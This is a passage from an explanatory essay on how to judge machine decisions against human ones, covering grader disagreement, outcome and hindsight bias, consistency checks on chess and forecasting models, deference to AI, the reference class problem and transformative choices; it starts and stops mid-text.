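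If there is a right verdict, one of the two physicians is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy can't be above about 89%. If their errors are independent, it is about 87%, the value of g at which 2g(1 − g) equals the disagreement rate of 0.225. If they share errors, it could be much lower. The 85% in the example is therefore not pessimistic.

Removing unusually harsh or lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones, but this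 pattern arises partly because answer quality was measured using the same verdicts.

Legal graders differ at least as visibly. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to exam-style cases in German law. Three graders independently marked each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. People had written 15 alone and 15 with AI help, and language models had written the other 15. The highest and lowest marks for each solution were on average 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale, where 50 is a pass.

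Nagl and colleagues also tested an AI grader. Its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the human graders' average, but only 0.64 for solutions written by language models. The AI and human graders tended to disagree about solutions that took a different route from the reference solution. The evidence is slight, since language models wrote only 15 of the solutions, but it suggests that unfamiliar reasoning is hard to mark, just as move 37 was hard to judge.

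### Grading with the result in view

Graders can also go wrong because they know how things turned out. *Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by a result that the person who made it could not have known. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published experiments in which students read about choices such as a doctor's decision to operate despite a known risk of death. The students rated the decision more highly if they read that the patient had survived, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. The students who were asked whether results should affect such ratings said they should not.

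Some of the experiments used gambles, where the result of the rejected option can also be known. The students rated a choice more highly if the rejected option had turned out badly. Even a complete table of potential outcomes would therefore not protect a grader from this bias. Comparing survival rates over thousands of patients is less vulnerable to it because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

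*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how easily anyone could have predicted it. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, mention a malpractice suit against a radiologist who had missed a cancer. The defence argued that only someone who already knew where the tumour was could have seen it on the original image. The plaintiff won over $800,000. The verdict doesn't show whether the defence was right, and a reviewer who knows where the tumour is can't find out by looking at the image. A hospital could test the defence's claim by mixing the image in with others and giving them to radiologists who don't know about the case.

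### Mistakes that people blame on the machine

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and pushed her into a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She suffered critical injuries. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the company took all its taxis off the road. About a year later, General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

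Lehner and Yeo call such an event a *counterfactual miss*, meaning a bad decision that a person would not have made without the machine. About a week earlier, Cruise had reported that its taxis caused 94% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers. Lehner and Yeo conclude that one freak accident outweighed a good safety record.

The example is weaker than they suggest. The 94% figure came from Cruise's own blog, and the 2024 comparison with San Francisco ride-hail drivers found Cruise had the higher crash rate. California's regulator complained not only about the accident but also that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

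The general argument doesn't depend on Cruise. Lehner and Yeo set it out with invented figures for radiologists who use AI to help them look for cancer. The figures for 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | Right either way | Right only with AI | Wrong only with AI | Wrong either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer (200 patients) | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| No cancer (800 patients) | 550 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

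With AI, the radiologists find 160 cancers instead of 145 and correctly clear 640 patients instead of 620. They do better overall even though the AI leads them to miss 10 cancers they would have found alone.

Lehner and Yeo value a cancer found at 2, a missed cancer at −10, a correct all-clear at 1 and a false alarm at −1. The average value per patient without AI is

(145 × 2 − 55 × 10 + 620 × 1 − 180 × 1)/1,000 = 0.18.

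With AI, it is

(160 × 2 − 40 × 10 + 640 × 1 − 160 × 1)/1,000 = 0.40.

The people who decide whether to use the AI also have to consider praise and blame. Lehner and Yeo set the blame for a cancer missed only because of the AI at −30, and the praise for a cancer found only because of the AI at 5. They assume that 80% of these misses come to light, because a missed cancer usually leads to an inquiry, but only 1% of these finds do, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Once they include smaller effects for healthy patients, praise and blame add up to about −0.25 per patient, almost all of it from eight discovered misses per 1,000 patients. That leaves the decision-makers with a value of 0.15, less than the 0.18 they had without AI.

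The result is sensitive to the invented numbers. If the blame for a miss were −26 instead of −30, the decision-makers would do slightly better with the AI than without it. If reviews also uncovered 80% of the cancers that only the AI had caught, the value would rise to 0.25. A hospital that investigates successes as carefully as failures could therefore give its decision-makers more reason to keep a useful machine.

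A harder problem is that a reviewer who blames the AI for a miss has to judge what the radiologist would have done without it, which nobody saw. As in the hospital example, the totals from a trial would not show which misses the AI caused. If radiologists missed 40 cancers with AI and 55 without, the AI could have caused anywhere from none to all of the 40 misses. Hindsight bias can easily distort the reviewer's judgement, because once the tumour's location is known, it seems obvious that the radiologist would have seen it. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate how many such mistakes the AI causes.

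The same lopsided scrutiny can hold back a better risk score. Suppose a parole board replaces its old score with a more accurate one. If the new score recommends release and the person commits a serious crime, journalists can check whether the old score would have recommended against release. If the new score keeps someone in prison whom the old one would have released, no crime follows, so nobody checks the old score. Lehner and Yeo suggest running the two scores side by side so that people can see the old score's mistakes too.

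They also simulated different ways of using the AI in radiology. In one, the AI settled a case by itself whenever it was confident. When they changed this so that it could flag cancers but never clear a patient by itself, nearly all the blame disappeared. In the setting where the AI and the radiologists disagreed most, protecting the decision-makers in this way modestly reduced the gain in patients' results, from 0.078 to 0.066.

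### Waiting, panels and answers that are easy to check

When the actual results become known, an evaluator can use them instead of a grader's opinion, as in scoring forecasts. But nobody will ever see how Clark would have behaved at home, and Sweden's mammography trial had to wait two years for its data on interval cancers. A recorded result can also be another expert's opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, which often decide whether a patient counts as having cancer. The pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline abnormalities.

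Panels help if the graders make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 93.9% of the time. With five graders, this rises to 97.3%, enough to grade a machine that is right 95% of the time. But if all the graders share the same mistaken belief about 10% of the questions, no panel can be right more than 90% of the time. For example, a panel of Go professionals in 2016 might well have voted against AlphaGo's move 37.

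Nagl and colleagues found that their graders' average marks had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 means that another such panel would give the same average marks. The average is therefore much steadier than any one grader's mark, though it would still contain any mistake the graders share.

Panels of AI graders are cheaper, but they disagree too. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had models from three developers grade medical answers and copies of those answers with planted errors. All three models reached the same verdict on only about 38% of the pairs, and each reached a different verdict on 8.8%.

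Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking 89 × 97 is quick. A delivery company can measure whether the machine's route is shorter than the dispatcher's without knowing the shortest possible route. Lehner and Yeo give the example of scientific discovery, where a machine proposes new materials or proteins and a laboratory tests them. These tests, which have no equivalent for bail decisions, weed out bad proposals, but they don't reveal a better material that the machine failed to propose.

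### Checking for contradictions

A grader who doesn't know the right answers can sometimes show that some of the machine's answers are wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for answers that can't all be correct. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is 40%, at least one of the two is wrong, and a grader can see this without knowing how good Argentina is.

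Fluri and colleagues tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, such failures became between 3 and 6.6 times rarer. A separate search aimed at finding failures found up to nine times more.

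The method also works for bail, where selective labels make ordinary grading difficult. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, then changed details of each criminal record and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to the defendant but granted it when the record was worse. We can tell that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing what the defendants would have done on release.

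Fluri and colleagues tested forecasting by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, the chance that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5 missed by more than 20 points in 52.6% of the pairs, and the stronger GPT-4 did so in 10.9%. On a more complex check involving conditional probabilities, GPT-4 failed badly 58.8% of the time.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, show how to calculate a minimum error from contradictory answers. They asked models for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. In one case, the answers were 40% for a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% for one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the third. Whatever the true chances are, at least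 one of the three answers must be off by at least a third of that gap, or about 1.1 points. This minimum error equals the profit per dollar staked that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model at its own odds, using a set of bets called a *Dutch book*.

Across 15 models, the average minimum error ranged from 0.2 to 20 points. The models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better, but a consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

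Some consistency checks predict accuracy better than others. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) correlated models' contradictions with their later forecasting errors on two sets of questions. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for one check on conditional probabilities, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the check that the probabilities of opposite events add up to 100%. On the second set, models that did worse on the latter check therefore tended to forecast slightly better. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably make them more accurate or help with other checks. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

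Newer models still contradict themselves, although researchers disagree about how much. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. Andrews and Sarkar found more contradictions when their questions linked several days or stocks, so the difference may be partly due to harder questions.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways of removing contradictions from the forecasts of GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast removed between 82% and 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The improvement was only 2.7% without access to the reasoning. *Revealed Rationality* (2026)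 cites a finding that training models on the results of their forecasts also makes them contradict themselves less. Training for accuracy may therefore improve consistency more than removing contradictions improves accuracy.

A machine that passes the checks may still be wrong, and one that fails them may still do better than a person. Leela contradicts itself but would beat every grandmaster, and psychologists have long found that people's probability judgements are inconsistent too. A court could give judges and a machine the same altered files and compare how often they contradicted themselves, provided that the judges didn't recognise the cases. The comparison wouldn't show which was right more often, because a judge who released everybody would never contradict herself but would sometimes be wrong.

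## How much a person's disagreement should count

Suppose the grader gives a second opinion on the machine's answers instead of marking them. As before, she is right 85% of the time, the machine is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 74 of the 400 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right on 57 of these and she is right on 17. They agree on the other 326 and are right on 323 of them.

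Without the person's judgement, the machine's answer has a 95% chance of being right. If she disagrees, that chance falls to 57/74, or 77%, and if she agrees, it rises to 323/326, or 99%. Her disagreement is therefore evidence against the machine's answer, but the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

The 74 disagreements also contain 17 of the machine's 20 mistakes. A hospital that can't re-examine all 400 cases might manage 74, and these are the ones to choose. But the re-examiner has to be right in more than 77% of them, or the hospital would do better to accept the machine's answers.

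Two people who disagree with the machine can outweigh it, even though it is more accurate than either of them. The machine is right 19 times for every mistake, and each person is right 17 times for every 3 mistakes. If one person disagrees, the odds that the machine is right are 19 to 17/3, or about 3.4 to 1. If two people disagree independently, the odds are 19 to (17/3)², or about 0.6 to 1, so the machine is probably wrong.

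### Shared mistakes

The value of a second opinion depends heavily on how many mistakes the person and the machine share. In this table, the person's accuracy stays at 85% and the machine's at 95%.

| Shared mistakes | Disagreements | Machine's mistakes she catches | Machine right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 (independent errors) | 74 | 17 | 77% | 99% |
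| 12 | 56 | 8 | 86% | 97% |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 94% |

In the bottom row, her disagreement is worthless and her agreement is no longer reassuring. This could happen if the machine learned from people with her training, or if both rely on the same blurred scan. A second machine that is right 95% of the time but shares 18 of the first one's 20 mistakes would catch only 2, far fewer than a less accurate person whose errors are independent would catch.

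Seeing the machine's answer first can also make a second opinion less useful. If the person copies the machine on a random half of the questions, she catches only 8 or 9 of its mistakes. Her remaining disagreements are as informative as before, but when she and the machine agree, they are right 97% of the time instead of 99%. So it is better to ask for her answer before showing her the machine's.

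### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a view called *preemption* for human authorities. It holds that someone who recognises a better judge should let that judge's verdict replace her own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the main argument for applying this view to machines. If a machine reliably outperforms you, any compromise between its answers and yours risks lowering your accuracy. In the example, if the person's answer is used in a random half of the 74 disagreements, the final answers are right on 360 of the 400 questions (90%), whereas the machine alone is right on 380 (95%).

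But preemption gets the level of confidence wrong. Someone who had replaced all her own reasons would be 95% sure of the machine's answer whether or not she had reached the same one herself. She should be 99% sure if she had and 77% sure if she had not, and the difference can change what she does. For example, an operation might be worthwhile only if a tumour is at least 90% likely. If the same percentages hold when the machine reports a tumour, a doctor who agrees should operate, but one who disagrees should order another test first, even though a tumour is still more likely than not.

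Lange's own objections are mostly about how people treat machines. A machine may overlook something the user knows, and its good record may lead her to assume it has already taken this into account. Human experts may hesitate or express doubt when a case is beyond their competence, but a machine may give no such warning. If the machine also gives no reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of its diagnosis is left with none. Consistency checks can expose some errors, but a doctor looking at a single diagnosis is unlikely to run them.

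Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which people add the machine's verdict to their own reasons. In practice, they should defer by default to a machine with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the machine;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees;
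- the user has independent reasons that the machine plausibly did not consider.

When none of these applies, Lange's rule leads to the same answer as preemption.

The condition about validation matters because a 95% record is an average. The machine might be right on 99% of 300 easy questions and 83% of 100 hard ones, while the person is right on 85% of both. Their overall records are the same as before, but on the hard questions she is right in 54% of their disagreements, so her answer should be used. To take advantage of this, she has to tell which questions are hard for the machine, and they may not be the ones that feel hard to her.

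Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the standard for this kind of deference. Narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question odd results.

### Accuracy without understanding

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate its predictions, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But it allows that a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert whose judgement others have reason to follow.

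A sailor who can't read the sky should head for harbour when the barometer falls sharply, even though a barometer doesn't understand the weather. A machine's lack of expertise therefore isn't reason enough to ignore it. Understanding becomes useful when circumstances change. If someone carries a barometer up a mountain, its reading also falls, but a person who knows that air pressure drops with height won't mistake this for a storm.

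A person and a machine working together also need a good record as a pair. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. If so, the pair may be less accurate than the machine alone, as they were when the person overruled the machine in half of their disagreements.

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry instead that machines will erode practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. People develop this ability to judge well in particular circumstances by making judgements. A judge who follows sentencing guidelines and a manager who lets software choose recruits both get less practice, and their judgement may get worse in other parts of life too. Eisikovits and Feldman consider the objection that people harmed by human misjudgement may care more about fairer decisions than about preserving anyone's skill, and reply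 that people value the ability to judge as well as good results.

That reply is weaker when other people bear the consequences of mistakes made in practice. A driver can turn off the satnav to practise finding the way, but if a judge rejects better advice to practise making decisions, any mistakes affect the arrestees.

Loss of skill would also make second opinions less useful. If the person's accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, she would disagree with the machine on 128 of the 400 questions instead of 74, and would catch 14 of its mistakes instead of 17. One remedy is for her to reach her own view before comparing it with the machine's. This keeps her in practice and her opinion independent, even if the machine's verdict takes effect. She will learn more if she later finds out which answer was right.

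### The broken leg

So far, the person has had no special reason to disagree. In his 1954 book, Meehl gave an example where the person does have one. An equation gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the equation, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

*The Actuary's Final Word* (Recht, 2025) places Meehl's book on the boundary between studying each person as a unique case and studying each person as a statistic. The broken leg is a good reason to change the prediction only because we know how broken legs affect people in general. So although the example seems to favour treating the professor as unique, the person who changes the prediction is still using a reference class, and a better one than the equation's.

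Most exceptions are less clear. The records also omit the threat that Clark's brother made in the courtroom, but nobody knows how much it raises the chance that Clark will commit a crime. A person who is alert to broken legs may also see them where there are none. If a real broken leg makes the formula wrong in 5 of 1,000 predictions, she might spot all 5 but also override the formula in 50 other cases for reasons that turn out not to matter. If the formula is right in 90% of those 50, she corrects 5 mistakes and adds a net 40. At that accuracy, her overrides reduce the total number of mistakes only if she raises no more than about six false alarms for every five real broken legs.

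In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) describes a similar trade-off in driving. It is sensible not to swerve for squirrels, because swerving may put the car in a ditch. That rule doesn't work for kangaroos, and a well-trained human driver may handle one better than a machine that has never encountered a kangaroo. But humans also tend to swerve for squirrels, which are far more common in most places, so a machine that can't recognise a kangaroo may still be safer overall.

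An evaluator who wants to know whether a person's exceptions improve on a formula should have that person record each exception, with the reason for it, before anyone knows the result. Cases in which the person follows the formula don't affect the comparison. When the outcome is visible whichever decision is made and both kinds of error count equally, the exceptions help if more than half of them are right. A short record can mislead, because someone guessing would be right in at least 26 of 40 exceptions about one time in 25. In a court, the test is limited to exceptions in which the judge releases someone the formula would detain, because no one can observe what detained people would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

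The recorded reasons are useful too. If judges cite threats in the courtroom often enough, an evaluator can add them to the formula and test whether it predicts new cases better. If it does, the judge noticed something predictive that the formula lacked, and the court can use it in every case instead of relying on her to remember it. The few judges who beat the risk score in the mid-Atlantic city would be the obvious ones to ask.

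### A human decision or a better one

A person affected by a decision may also think that the rule behind it should not apply to them. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three factors for judging whether a data-driven rule respects people's right to be an exception: how individualised the rule is, how much uncertainty remains and how much harm the decision could do.

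Some laws go further and require a human to be involved. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as it took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community.

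In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers why people might want a human to decide. They might expect a human decision to be more accurate, want to take part and give their reasons, want individual consideration, or fear the wider effects of machine decisions on society. Huq finds that none of these reasons justifies a general right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality.

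Two of his examples support opposite conclusions about how much a person's disagreement should count. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower success rate. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

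Taylor's case suggests a compromise in which machines decide and people hear appeals. But Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* points out that appeals can increase the number of errors. If wealthy parents contest low grades that their children deserved, human reviewers may wrongly raise those grades.

Whether appeals help depends on who appeals and how good the reviewer is. Suppose a reviewer is right 85% of the time and hears 100 appeals. If 20 of the grades were wrong, she corrects 17 of them and wrongly changes 12 of the 80 correct ones. If only 10 were wrong, she corrects 8 or 9 and wrongly changes 13 or 14. Her reviews reduce errors only if more than 15% of the contested grades were wrong. Taylor's appeal was better suited to human review because a person could check the facts.

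The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with Huq and finds no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to fix. Solove and Matsumi object that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle. They add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision.

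Huq accepts part of this objection. He would not use machines for morally charged judgements, or where there is no suitable outcome to predict, as when there is no good measure of job performance. Cox doubts that the exception for moral judgements will last if it rests on what machines can't do, because newer ones can imitate moral reasoning, but does not conclude that machines should take over such decisions.

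### Not knowing what to value

A right to the better decision does little to help people who don't know what would make a decision better. Cox calls this *normative uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain after someone has learned all the relevant facts. It also differs from disagreement, because a judge sitting alone can be unsure how much weight to give a defendant's liberty.

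Cox gives two cases against the obvious solution, which is to build a machine that follows the most plausible theory. In the first, the theory that the judge thinks likelier allows her to rule either way, while its rival requires her to rule for the plaintiff. Ruling for the plaintiff is permissible on both theories, but a machine that follows only the likelier one might rule for the defendant. In the second, the judge is at least 90% confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake. On the rival theory, ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. A machine that follows only the theory she favours would risk the huge mistake to avoid the minor one.

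The same thing can happen with the loss weight w. Imagine a judge who is 90% confident that w should be 0.2 but sees a 10% chance that it should be 5, because jailing a harmless person may be a grave injustice. If Clark has a 20% chance of committing a crime, release is the better bet whenever w is above 0.25, as calculated earlier. The judge would detain him if she used only her favoured value of 0.2. But the average of her two values, weighted by her confidence in each, is 0.68, so she should release him.

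A programmer could also give the machine the average, so this example doesn't show that a human should decide. Cox notes, however, that rival theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, and then nobody can calculate a meaningful average. Human judges have the same problem. They can at least reconsider it in each case, though they may not do it well.

Cox also uses normative uncertainty to challenge a common argument for human judges, that they can explain their decisions while opaque machines cannot. A judge who releases Clark because of a theory she thinks has only a 10% chance of being right may not say so in her written opinion. Her stated reasons would then differ from her actual ones, even if she acted rationally and had no improper motive.

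This kind of uncertainty also affects how much the judge's disagreement should count. A machine's record of predicting rearrests is no evidence about the right value of w. If the judge and the machine both put Clark's risk at 20% and she still wants to release him, nobody can dismiss her view on the grounds that the machine is usually right when they disagree about risk.

Cox thinks the difficult question is how many cases a single choice about values should cover. Driverless cars probably need rules fixed in advance, because there is no time to debate just before a collision. Courts have more time, and confronting hard cases may be part of their purpose. But if a judge chooses w separately at each hearing, two people with the same risk and record may get different decisions.

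## Choices with no similar case or no common measure of value

Judges rule on bail so often that an evaluator who doubts a comparison between a judge and a machine can collect more cases. But a government decides about a particular war only once. If a machine disagrees with the government's advisers, nobody can rerun the war to test the other choice, and people may not agree on which past wars resemble it. Evaluators have a different problem if they know how both options would turn out but can't rank the results, or if the choice changes the values of the person who has to live with it.

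### One takeover, two track records

Suppose an airline's directors are considering whether to buy a foreign airline. These figures for past takeovers are invented.

| Past cases counted as similar | Takeovers | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airlines buying airlines | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Companies in any industry buying a foreign rival | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Airlines buying foreign airlines | 4 | 2 (50%) |

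If a success would gain the airline $100 million and a failure would lose it $100 million, it should buy only if the chance of success is above 50%. The 60% rate in the first row favours buying, and the 30% rate in the second favours staying out. The third row fits the case best, but it covers only four takeovers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%. Averaging the first two rates isn't justified either, because takeovers that belong to both groups could succeed more or less often than either group as a whole.

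This is the *reference class problem*. The estimate depends on which past cases someone counts as similar, and the data don't determine which ones to count. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help the directors, since the first two classes both have reasonable statistics and neither contains the other.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. Suppose a director says that her 40% is a degree of confidence, not a frequency. If any degree of confidence is as good as any other, her figure gives the airline no guidance. If her confidence ought to fit the evidence, someone still has to say which past takeovers are evidence. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual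 case* (2023) similarly argues that the real difficulty is finding out which objective considerations should constrain people's confidence. Hájek suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. The chance of success is 60% given that this is an airline takeover and 30% given that it is a foreign one, and there may be no further, unconditional chance.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, though statistics alone can't solve it for a single case. In the earlier example of 100 released people, 22 rearrests showed that the machine's 20% was a much better forecast than the judge's 40%. One takeover provides much less evidence. If the machine puts the chance of success at 60% and the chair of the board puts it at 30%, a success doubles the odds in favour of the machine's forecast (0.6/0.3), and a failure multiplies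 the odds in favour of the chair's by 1.75 (0.7/0.4). If the airline doesn't buy, there is no result to test either forecast against.

With wars, the class of similar cases may consist of one memorable case. When US officials debated sending troops to Vietnam in 1965, some of them compared it with the defence of South Korea. George Ball, who opposed sending troops, compared it with France's defeat in Vietnam a decade earlier.

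An evaluator can still report how much the choice of class matters. If a successful takeover would gain $300 million and a failure would lose $100 million, buying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25%. The success rates in both large classes are above 25%, so the directors don't need to settle which class is right. The evaluator can also break the disagreement into smaller forecasts, such as whether regulators will approve the deal or how much the merged airline will save on maintenance. Some of these have better reference classes, and some will have results whether or not the takeover succeeds.

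Another option is to look at the adviser's record instead of the record of similar takeovers. A machine that has given good advice on 200 business decisions deserves some trust on the next one. But this still depends on having similar cases. If the 200 decisions were all about ticket prices, they may be a poor guide to its advice on buying an airline.

### When neither career is better

Suppose Nadia could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and knows in detail how each career would go. She thinks neither is better than the other. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang use what is now called the *small-improvement argument* to reject the obvious explanation, that the careers are equally good.

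1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with an extra £1,000 a year is better than the law career without it.
3. The law career with the extra £1,000 is still not better than the music career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.

So the original careers are not equally good. If they were, a small improvement to either one would settle the choice, as adding a penny to one of two £20 notes settles which to take.

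Raz concludes that such options can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. Her argument starts with a musician who plays badly to empty rooms all her life. That career is clearly worse than the law career, so the two are comparable. A series of tiny improvements would turn it into the music career Nadia could have. Chang argues that no tiny improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so the final pair must be comparable too. Critics answer that similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand stays a heap no matter how many grains someone removes one by one.

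Others doubt the first and third premises. Perhaps one career is better and Nadia can't tell which, in which case it's no surprise that £1,000 doesn't remove her doubt. Chang replies with cases in which little seems to be hidden. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to them, and may still find this when the tea is slightly improved.

John Broome suggests that the difficulty comes from the word "better", which may be vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle whether they are. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the law career is better.

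If Nadia would have chosen law and a machine persuades her to choose music, these views disagree about whether either of them chose the worse career. If one career is better but nobody can find out which, then one of them did. On Raz's view and on Chang's, neither did. On Broome's view, the question has no definite answer. In all of these cases, an evaluator has no grounds for marking either choice wrong.

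A series of choices can still contain a mistake. Suppose Nadia is offered a law job at £51,000 a year. The machine advises her to give it up for a place in an orchestra and, a day later, to give up the orchestra for the same law job at £50,000. Neither swap gives her something worse than she gave up, but she ends up with the same job for £1,000 a year less. As with the consistency checks on chess programs, an evaluator can see the mistake without knowing how to rank law against music.

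Many pairs of outcomes are also easy to rank even though the values involved have no common measure. Suppose a doctor and a machine propose plans for the same patient, and there is no agreed way to trade length of life against freedom from pain. The table shows the doctor's plan and three that the machine might propose.

| | Years of life | Months of severe pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor's plan | 10 | 2 |
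| Machine's plan A | 11 | 1 |
| Machine's plan B | 12 | 5 |
| Machine's plan C | 12 | 8 |

Plan A is better than the doctor's on both length of life and pain, so the evaluator doesn't need to weigh one against the other. Plan B adds 24 months of life and 3 months of severe pain, so it is better for anyone who would give up fewer than 8 months of life to avoid a month of that pain. If every reasonable patient would give up between 1 and 6 months, plan B is better than the doctor's for all of them. Plan C adds the same 24 months of life but 6 months of severe pain, so it is better only for patients who would give up fewer than 4 months. Because 4 is within the reasonable range, the evaluator can't give a verdict that holds for everyone.

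Choosing the range from 1 to 6 is a value judgement that someone has to defend. But people often find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number. In Dane County, for example, people who disagree about whether the loss weight should be 2 or 10 can still agree that the data favour the judge over the risk score.

### Choices that change the chooser

Nadia was supposed to know how each career would go for her. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know this for some choices. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if people can't know what it is like until they have it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a first child, which can be transformative in both ways. On her account, a woman who has no children can't work out how good parenthood would be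 for her by imagining it. If she becomes a parent, her values may also change from those she held when she made the decision.

Someone deciding whether to become a parent could ask parents or read surveys of them. Paul objects that those parents may differ from her in the ways that matter, so the reference class problem returns. Paul also thinks that someone who settles such a question by statistics alone gives up something important, because her own view of her life no longer guides her. Paul suggests that people could instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

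The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can be uncertain about how much they would value something, just as they can be uncertain about the weather. If the woman thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 9 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth 2, its expected value is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. Not knowing what an experience is like is then ordinary uncertainty, provided she has some sensible basis for the 70%.

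Changing values are harder to deal with. Suppose that these are the ratings she would give each life after living one of them.

| | Her ratings if she has a child | Her ratings if she doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life with a child | 8 | 4 |
| Life without a child | 3 | 7 |

She will later be glad of whichever choice she makes. A survey of people like her would find that both parents and people without children were content and thought they had chosen well. Their satisfaction can't show which life was better, because each life gives people values that lead them to approve of it. Elizabeth Harman has argued more generally that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason for doing something. Parents who love their child will usually be glad they had that child, even if waiting five years would have been wiser.

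Her two future selves may use the scale differently, so the 8 may not mean more than the 7, and the scores alone don't show that she should have the child. Comparing them also gives no weight to what she values now.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose that she now rates life with a child at 5 and life without one at 6, and gives weight a to her present self and 1 − a to her future self. Then

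value of having a child = 5a + 8(1 − a) = 8 − 3a,

value of not having one = 6a + 7(1 − a) = 7 − a.

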